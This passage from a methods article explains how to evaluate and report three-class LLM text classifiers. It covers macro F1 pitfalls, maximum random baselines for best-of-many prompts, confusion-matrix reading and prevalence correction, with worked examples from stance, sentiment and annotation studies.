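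An LLM can lower macro F1 by giving an answer outside the three labels. Unless the user specifies the labels, scikit-learn averages F1 over every label that appears in the reference data or the predictions. If an LLM answers "unclear" for a single post, "unclear" becomes a fourth class with an F1 of 0, and the car-ban classifier's macro F1 drops from 0.575 to about 0.43. Specifying the three real labels prevents this, and the "unclear" answer still counts as a miss for the post's true class.

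### Choosing the best of many prompts

Researchers often try many prompts on the same items and report the best result. Some prompts score well by luck, so the highest score is usually above that prompt's true score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true support F1 of 0.459, each measured with a standard error of 0.063. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average 0.58. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, which is more realistic for prompts that differ only in wording, the highest will still average 0.51.

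Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. They called this the maximum random baseline. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n items right, the probability that the best of t independent guessers gets exactly k right is

F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t

The best guesser's expected accuracy is the sum of each k times its probability, divided by n. With two equally likely answers and 100 items, the expected accuracy is 0.50 for one guesser and 0.575 for the best of ten. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach 0.575.

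They tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 16 multiple-choice tasks with at most 200 items each. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 prompts with different examples, in versions with one, two and four examples. The best prompt beat the usual baseline, the expected accuracy of a single random guesser, in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it didn't beat the maximum random baseline. For uncompressed models, the share was 16%.

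The best prompt was also more likely to beat chance on held-out items when it exceeded the stronger baseline (92% of the time) than when it exceeded the usual one (81%). But the stronger baseline missed 21% of the prompts that did beat chance, while the usual baseline missed 2%.

The problem is smaller when models are strong or test sets are large. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed published results from other researchers who had tried ten prompts per task, and only 3.3% and 6.0% of the results that beat the usual baseline did not beat the stronger one. But readers often can't make this check. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of evaluations.

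Yauney and Mimno used accuracy and left F1 to future research. Their guessers choose each label equally often, which makes the baseline too easy to beat when one class dominates. On the 200 car-ban posts, the best of 200 such guessers would have an accuracy of about 0.43, while a program that always answers "neutral" would get 0.80.

The idea can be extended to a rare class by using same-rate guessers. This extension is not part of their paper. Each guesser gives the label "support" to 41 random posts, as the classifier does. If it gets c of them right, its F1 is 2c / (41 + 20), and c follows the hypergeometric distribution. The expected F1 of the best guesser is then:

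| Guessers | Best F1 for support, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.224 |
| 50 | 0.269 |
| 200 | 0.301 |

The limit of 0.182 for blind strategies applies to the expected score of one attempt, so the best of ten can easily exceed it. Suppose a prompt labels 41 posts as support and nine are correct, for an F1 of 0.295. A single guesser scores at least that high 0.8% of the time, but the best of 200 guessers does so 80% of the time, so the score is good evidence of skill only if few prompts were tried. The best of 200 guessers would match the car-ban classifier's F1 of 0.459 with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 posts, the best F1 among 200 guessers would average only about 0.2.

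Real prompts use the label at different rates and make similar mistakes, so independent guessers are a rough comparison. Shuffling the reference labels solves both problems:

1. Shuffle the reference labels among the posts.
2. Score every prompt's existing predictions against the shuffled labels and keep the highest F1 for support.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the highest F1 is at least as high as the best prompt's real score.

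This needs no further calls to the LLM, but it only tests whether the best prompt beats chance. To estimate how good that prompt is, the researcher has to score it once on posts that weren't used to choose it.

### How many rare items a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new prompt raises recall for support from 0.70 to 0.80, and runs both prompts on the same posts. The number of supporters needed depends on how often the prompts disagree. Say the new prompt finds 15% of supporters that the old one misses, and the old one finds 5% that the new one misses. The variance of the difference for each supporter is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs

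(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.19 / 0.10² ≈ 150 supporters

Finding 150 supporters means labelling about 1,500 random posts if 10% come from supporters, and 6,000 if 2.5% do. Testing each prompt on different posts would take about 290 supporters per prompt. With only 20 supporters, the prompts would disagree on about four. Even if the new prompt were right on all four, that would be weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good prompts would split four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

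The calculation for F1 has the same form, but F1's variance also depends on the false alarms, so Hong and colleagues estimate that variance from a small pilot test. But the pilot's estimate of the size of the difference can be wrong. In their phone-sensor example, a pilot with three people suggested that a smaller model's macro F1 would be 0.015 lower than a larger model's, but on the other 25 people it was 0.072 lower.

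Researchers can reduce the amount of labelling by adding supporters' posts to the test set and then rescaling the confusion matrix to the real mix of classes, as described earlier. The added posts have to be typical of supporters' posts. If researchers find them by searching for phrases like "I support the ban", the posts will probably be easier to classify than average, which would make the measured recall too high.

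## Reading a confusion matrix and what to report

Even in a large test set, two classifiers can have the same precision, recall and F1 on every class and still make different mistakes. Here is the car-ban classifier (A) next to another one (B):

| Reference label | A: neutral | A: support | A: oppose | B: neutral | B: support | B: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 560 | 120 | 120 | 560 | 135 | 105 |
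| Support | 15 | 70 | 15 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Oppose | 15 | 15 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The correct counts and all the totals are the same, so every score discussed so far, including kappa and the Matthews coefficient, is also the same. But B labels 30 of the 100 supporters as opponents and never labels an opponent as a supporter. If the campaign group used B to find opponents to argue with, 30 of its own supporters would be on the list.

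### Which classes, and in which direction

If a paper gives the size, precision and recall of each class, a reader can work out how often the model mixed up any two classes, though not in which direction. The errors for a class are the items the model missed plus the items it wrongly included. For the car-ban classifier this is 30 + 135 = 165 for support, 165 for oppose and 240 + 30 = 270 for neutral. Adding the errors for support and oppose counts every mix-up between those two classes twice and every mix-up with neutral once. Subtracting the errors for neutral removes the latter, so the number of support–oppose mix-ups is

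(165 + 165 − 270) / 2 = 30

This works only if there are three classes and every item has a valid label. The reader needs the matrix itself to see which classes were mistaken for which.

The direction of errors matters when researchers compare two sides. Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, trained a classifier to label Reddit comments about the war in Gaza as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. On the 1,057 test comments, it labelled 40 of the 309 pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian (12.9%), but only 30 of the 462 pro-Palestinian ones as pro-Israel (6.5%). It then labelled 16.3% of 2.7 million comments pro-Israel and 15.1% pro-Palestinian. If each side's true share were about 16%, these errors would move a net one percentage point or so of all comments from pro-Israel to pro-Palestinian, which is almost as large as the measured gap of 1.2 points. A single person labelled the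 test comments, so part of the asymmetry could come from that person's judgement.

### Dividing by rows or by columns

Many papers print proportions instead of counts. Dividing each count by its row total gives a *row-normalised* matrix, which has the recalls on its diagonal. Dividing by the column total gives a *column-normalised* matrix, with the precisions on its diagonal. For the car-ban classifier they look like this:

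| Reference label | Row: neutral | Row: support | Row: oppose | Column: neutral | Column: support | Column: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.949 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Support | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.073 |
| Oppose | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.341 |

The row version shows how the classifier labels each kind of post. The column version shows what a user finds among the posts given a particular label and, like precision, depends on the mix of classes. The 120 neutral posts labeled support are 15% of the neutral row and 58.5% of the support column. Someone who saw only the row version might think that neutral posts are a minor problem for the support label, even though they make up most of the posts given that label.

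The row version is better for comparing the habits of several models. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), LLMs judged whether companies' reports met the requirements of international accounting standards, with the answers "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Three of the models made very different errors:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not applicable" items labelled "no" | 47.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
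| "No" items labelled "not applicable" | 0.2% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| "Yes" items labelled "no" | 14.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini both confuse "no" with "not applicable", but in opposite directions. The reference label was a vote among the models, so these percentages measure disagreement with the majority, not with human judgement. Without the row totals, a reader also can't calculate precision or tell whether GPT-4.1's 47.2% affects thousands of items or a few.

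*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) avoids this problem by printing both the count and the row percentage in each cell, so a reader can calculate the column percentages from the counts.

### Setting the neutral answers aside

A model can separate opinions from neutral posts without being able to tell support from opposition. Suppose a classifier treats neutral posts exactly as the car-ban classifier does and labels 85 of the 100 supporters and 85 of the 100 opponents as having an opinion, but picks the side by coin toss. It gets 42.5 supporters right on average, so its F1 for support is 85 / 305 = 0.279. That is higher than the best blind strategy (0.182) and the same-rate guesser (0.134), even though the classifier can't distinguish supporters from opponents.

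A simple check is to keep only the posts where both the reference label and the prediction take a side, and to count how often they agree. For the car-ban classifier there are 170 such posts:

| Reference label | Predicted support | Predicted oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 70 | 15 |
| Oppose | 15 | 70 |

The classifier picks the right side for 140 of them, or 82%, while a coin toss would be right half the time. If the classifier instead answered "neutral" on a random half of all posts, this figure would still be 82%, but its F1 for support would fall from 0.459 to 0.346.

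The check works with fairly small samples. In a test set of 200 posts with the same mix, about 34 would remain, and the classifier would get 28 of them right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about once in 10,000 tries. If one side is much more common than the other, a model can score well by always choosing it. The researcher should then look at each row of the small table separately or calculate kappa for the table.

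Oded chose between classifiers by the average F1 of the two opinionated classes, arguing that this score reflects only how well a classifier separates them. But the score also falls when the classifier labels an example from either class "undefined", as does the two-class F1 from the 2016 stance contest.

The stance comparison by Li and colleagues, from October 2026, shows how much this can matter. For each model they counted the errors between every pair of labels on 2,584 items from Chinese conversations. These counts and the F1 scores together determine the number of correct answers in each class, because the denominator of F1 (predicted + actual) equals twice the correct answers plus the errors involving that class. The correct answers calculated this way match the published accuracy for all five models, and they give the share of sides each model got right:

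| Model | Neutral F1 | Favour–against errors | Errors involving neutral | Right side, when both labels take one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.587 | 35 | 620 | 98% of 1,524 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.640 | 101 | 609 | 93% of 1,434 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.649 | 275 | 803 | 74% of 1,039 |
| Jev | 0.590 | 373 | 702 | 73% of 1,376 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.614 | 462 | 711 | 65% of 1,307 |

DeepSeek has the highest neutral F1 but picks the wrong side about a quarter of the time, while GPT-5.6 has the lowest neutral F1 and almost never picks the wrong side. The F1 scores for favour and against are a better guide, but they can also mislead. DeepSeek scores well below Jev on favour (0.512 versus 0.596), even though both models pick the right side about equally often, because DeepSeek loses more points by confusing favour with neutral.

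Li and colleagues suggest that Jev has trouble working out who is agreeing with whom. Long conversations alone don't explain its errors, because it trails GPT-5.6 in macro F1 by more in conversations with two turns (22.7 percentage points) than in those with six or more (14.2 points).

The last column includes only items to which both the model and the reference labels assign a side. DeepSeek has about 500 fewer of these items than GPT-5.6. If the items it does have are mostly easy ones, the 74% makes DeepSeek look better than it is. A researcher who reports this figure should also report how many items it leaves out.

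### The Slovenian newspapers

*Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* shows what a reader can learn from an ordinary table of precision, recall and F1. The researchers studied how two Slovenian dailies, one Catholic and one liberal, portrayed groups such as Germans and Czechs before 1915. They tested four language models on 371 mentions of these groups and chose GaMS, which its developers had adapted to Slovenian.

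The paper doesn't print a confusion matrix for GaMS, but it gives the size, precision and recall of each class. Multiplying the recall by the class size gives the number of correct labels, and dividing that by the precision gives the number of predicted labels. For neutral, this is 0.739 × 287 = 212 and 212 / 0.858 = 247. The table compares the resulting scores with the two baselines from earlier:

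| | Actual | Correct | Predicted | F1 | Same-rate guesser | Constant for that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 287 | 212 | 247 | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.872 |
| Negative | 44 | 33 | 94 | 0.478 | 0.162 | 0.212 |
| Positive | 40 | 12 | 30 | 0.343 | 0.092 | 0.195 |

The predicted counts add up to 371, as they should. They also show two small misprints in the paper's comparison of models, which gives GaMS an accuracy of 0.695 instead of 0.693 (257 / 371) and a negative F1 of 0.488 instead of 0.478. A companion paper, *Benchmarking LLMs for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification in Slovene Historical Periodicals* (Munda, Dobranić and colleagues, 2026), has the correct values.

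A program that always answers "neutral" would have an accuracy of 0.774 and a higher neutral F1 than GaMS. GaMS's F1 scores for negative and positive are much lower than its neutral F1, but they are far above what a program could expect to get without reading the text. The F1 scores alone would therefore give the misleading impression that GaMS is good at recognising neutral mentions and poor at the rest.

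GaMS did learn something about all three classes, and the evidence is easiest to see in the two with the lowest F1. It labels 33 negative items correctly, compared with an average of 11 (standard deviation about 3) if its labels were shuffled. For positive items it gets 12 right, compared with 3 (about 2), and for neutral items 212, compared with 191 (about 4). Its macro recall is 0.596, compared with 0.333 for guessing, and its kappa is about 0.31.

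These totals don't determine the off-diagonal cells, but they leave only five possible matrices. The pair calculation gives 68 mix-ups between neutral and negative, 42 between neutral and positive, and 4 between negative and positive. When GaMS and the annotator both labelled a mention as positive or negative, their labels matched in 45 of 49 cases. Always answering "negative" would have been right in at most 37 of those cases. Almost all of GaMS's errors are therefore about whether a mention expresses an opinion.

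#### Why the researchers chose GaMS

The researchers chose GaMS because it had the highest accuracy, the highest weighted F1 (0.708) and the best neutral F1, and because neutral mentions dominate the newspapers. These are weak reasons, because the program that always answers "neutral" beats GaMS on accuracy and neutral F1 and reaches 0.675 on weighted F1. Another model, Gemma, had a slightly higher macro F1 (0.555 against 0.538), and GaMS got only five more mentions right, so the test gives little reason to prefer either model. GaMS may still have been a sensible choice, but these scores don't establish it.

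Munda and colleagues warn that GaMS assigns "negative" too often and misses many positive mentions, so summaries of the newspapers could understate positive coverage. They argue that a model's F1 matters less to historians than whether its labels support a valid interpretation. Because only one annotator labelled each mention, the study has no measure of agreement between annotators, and they advise readers to treat the aggregated results as "directional tendencies".

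The counts support the warning about positive mentions, but they show that GaMS overuses "negative" mainly because neutral mentions are so common. It labelled 94 mentions negative when only 44 were, including about 20% of the neutral ones. If the three classes were equally common, it would label about 34% of mentions negative, which is close to the true share of one third. It would label only 12% or 13% positive, so it seems to underuse "positive" whatever the class mix.

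The researchers also describe the neutral shares as comparatively robust. But in the test, GaMS labelled 66.6% of mentions neutral when 77.4% were, an error of almost 11 percentage points. Its estimate of the positive share was off by less than 3 points.

Munda and colleagues also give separate results for nouns (such as "Germans") and adjectives (such as "German"). Because GaMS found every negative adjective, a reader can reconstruct the full matrix for adjectives:

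| Reference label | Predicted neutral | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 120 | 27 | 11 |
| Negative | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Positive | 8 | 2 | 10 |

GaMS correctly labelled ten of the 20 positive adjectives but only two of the 20 positive nouns. It labelled nine nouns positive in total, and nine nouns picked at random would have included one positive noun on average. So there is almost no evidence that GaMS can detect praise when a noun names the group, and the overall F1 of 0.343 does not show this.

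When GaMS labelled all 2.65 million mentions, its labels for Czechs were overwhelmingly negative in both dailies, although historians describe Slovenian society as sympathetic to them. Munda and colleagues suspect that the model picked up reports of conflict in Bohemia, because Slovenian uses the same adjective for Czech and Bohemian. The confusion matrix shows that 29 of the 42 adjectives GaMS labelled negative in the test were not negative, so misread adjectives could well explain part of the result.

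### Finding the cause of an error

A confusion matrix locates errors without explaining them. If a model labels many supporters neutral, it may be misreading them, but the instructions may also be unclear or the human labels wrong. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a procedure for telling these causes apart before anyone uses an LLM on a whole collection:

1. Find the suspicious classes. These are the class with clearly the lowest F1 and the class with the largest gap between precision and recall, provided that a bootstrap interval rules out chance.
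2. Use the confusion matrix to see which classes the model confuses with them.
3. Read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern, together with the written definitions, and decide on the cause.
4. Rewrite a definition only if the same fault in the wording recurs in most of those texts.
5. Test the old and new definitions on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 3 has four possible verdicts. If the definition clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If it supports the model's answer, or if similar texts have different human labels, the error is in the reference labels. If the definition is ambiguous or contradicts itself, it needs rewording. If it doesn't cover the case, experts have to decide what the category should mean.

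When one class dominates, the gap in step 1 may come only from the class proportions, as it does for the car-ban classifier's support label. Tai and Li largely avoid this by sampling about the same number of texts from each class where they can. A researcher with a skewed test set could first rescale the matrix so that each true class has the same total.

Tai and Li tried the procedure with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on two sets of definitions. One set is for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types, including a fallback category called "other". The model's F1 for "other" was only 0.404, and it labelled 30% of the reports in that category as assassinations. The definitions were partly responsible. The entry for "assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim, and the entry for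 "other" gave little guidance on when to use it. Tai and Li rewrote both entries.

Another category, government attacks on civilians, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46. Its reference labels were inconsistent, counting some reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts as attacks on civilians and almost identical reports as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li did not change the category's definition, because rewriting it to match such labels would raise F1 without improving anything.

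The other set of definitions sorts statements by European leaders after summits according to whether the leader claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. "Descriptive" is the fallback category and makes up 60.5% of the full collection. Llama overused it, and 29 of the 70 statements it labelled descriptive belonged in other categories. Under one rule, statements about what Europe "must" do counted as descriptive, while under another, leaders could be labelled as claiming credit for future actions. The new wording made the label depend on whether the statement credits anyone.

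These are the F1 scores on the held-out texts (1,045 news reports and 321 statements):

| Class | Old definitions | New definitions | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.031 to +0.185 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.005 to +0.090 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | −0.027 to +0.088 |
| All 12 types (macro F1) | 0.731 | 0.734 | −0.011 to +0.017 |
| Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 | +0.017 to +0.115 |
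| Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.000 to +0.079 |
| Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 | −0.063 to +0.023 |
| All four types (macro F1) | 0.651 | 0.679 | 0.000 to +0.060 |

The new wording improved the results it was meant to improve. "Riot" improved although nobody had edited its definition, because the model labelled fewer riots "other". The F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly, and someone who judged the change by that score alone would have rejected it. Recall for attacks on civilians also fell, from 0.33 to 0.26, which macro F1 does not show.

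Tai and Li repeated the test with a second model, Gemma 4. The new definitions for political violence helped it too, but the gains on the summit statements didn't carry over. A rewording based on Gemma's errors raised its F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Some problems therefore come from the definitions and others from how a particular model interprets them. Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the human labels better, not that the new definition describes the concept better.

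In stance detection, a neutral category defined as "everything else" is an obvious one to check by reading misclassified posts. Reading ten takes a few minutes and might show that the annotators' labels for sarcasm or news links don't match the prompt's definition.

### Correcting estimated class shares

Researchers often want to know what share of a large collection belongs to each class, and a classifier's raw counts can be badly off. They can use the row-normalised matrix to correct the counts by inverting Collot and colleagues' formula for a judge's reported rate. For the car-ban classifier, the share of "support" labels is 0.15 + 0.55p, where p is the true share of supporters, so p is (share of "support" labels − 0.15) / 0.55. In the running example this is (0.205 − 0.15) / 0.55 = 0.10, the true share. When the errors are less even, each label's equation includes all three true shares,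 and the researcher solves the equations together.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that this method works only if the row proportions stay fixed, which is also what estimating precision on new texts requires. The shares of the classes may differ. A researcher could instead use the column proportions to estimate how many posts under each label really belong to each class, but those change with the mix. Suppose that a new collection is 75% neutral, 20% support and 5% oppose:

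| | Neutral | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Shares of the labels | 56.3% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| Corrected with the old rows | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Corrected with the old columns | 79.0% | 11.6% | 9.4% |

Such corrections can be large, especially for rare labels. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human checks of the model's labels to adjust estimates of how many of 2,977 British police logs mention various problems. The share with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%.

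The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.55 turns an error of one percentage point in the share of labels into an error of 1.8 points. If the classifier treats two classes identically, as the coin-tossing one does with supporters and opponents, the equations have no unique solution, so no correction can recover the split between them.

Errors in the matrix itself also matter, especially for rare classes. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review grades and used 200 labelled papers to estimate the matrix. For "weak accept", the correction brought the estimate from 312 to 265, close to the true 250. For "strong accept", it moved the estimate from 43 to 57, no closer to the true 50. They suggest merging rare categories or collecting more labelled examples of them. The interval for a corrected share should also account for uncertainty in the error rates. *AuAu*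 (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in LLMs, does this by resampling the human-labelled items along with the model's answers.

If the labelled posts are a random sample of the new collection, the researcher can just count the human labels instead of using the correction. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven LLM judges on human preferences between chatbot answers. With the same number of human labels, counting was more precise for all seven. Their formula implies that a two-class judge with equal recall on both classes needs a recall of at least about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise.

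Assuming fixed rows would be risky for the Slovenian newspapers. GaMS found all 13 negative adjectives but only 20 of the 31 negative nouns, so its recall for "negative" depends on how often a newspaper uses each form. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each such group and combining the corrected results. With only 13 negative adjectives, though, the adjective matrix would be very uncertain.

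### A reporting template

A report on a three-way classifier should contain the following items. The last column uses the car-ban classifier as an example.

| Item | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items per class, and how the researchers chose them | Readers can compare the mix with that of their own texts | 800 neutral, 100 support, 100 oppose, drawn at random |
| Full confusion matrix in counts | Shows which classes the model confuses, and in which direction | The nine counts, with reference labels in the rows |
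| Prediction rate of each label | Helps to detect a default answer | 59%, 20.5% and 20.5% |
| Recall and precision of each class | Separates missed items from wrongly included ones | Support: 0.70 and 0.341 |
| Same-rate and constant baselines for each F1 | Shows how much of the score needs no reading of the text | Neutral: 0.806, against 0.679 and 0.889. Support: 0.459, against 0.134 and 0.182 |
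| One average, with its formula and the reason for choosing it | Prevents a choice of whichever average looks best | Macro recall, 0.70, because the mix in later use is unknown |
| 95% intervals, with the method | Shows which differences could be luck | Recall for support: 0.60 to 0.78 (Wilson) |
| Number of invalid replies in each class, and their treatment | Reveals items that would otherwise vanish from the scores | None (they would have counted as misses) |

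The simplest way to report invalid replies is to add a fourth column to the matrix, so that each row still adds up to the size of its class. *Beyond Hard Labels* instead limits one of its comparisons to the 2,974 comments for which all three models gave a valid prediction. This makes the comparison fair, but a reader also needs to know how many comments of each class were excluded. An extra row can be useful too. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which sorts uses of the verb "consider" into three grammatical patterns, adds a row for nine sentences that fit none of the patterns and that an earlier step had missed. The model made only 12 mistakes in 1,428 sentences, but the paper still recommends examining them because even a few errors can be systematic.

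If a paper has room for only one item, it should report the confusion matrix as counts. Readers can then calculate the class sizes, prediction rates, precision and recall, both baselines, any average and simple confidence intervals. Only the researchers can say how they chose the texts, whether several came from the same author, how many prompts they tried and what they did with replies that contained no label.
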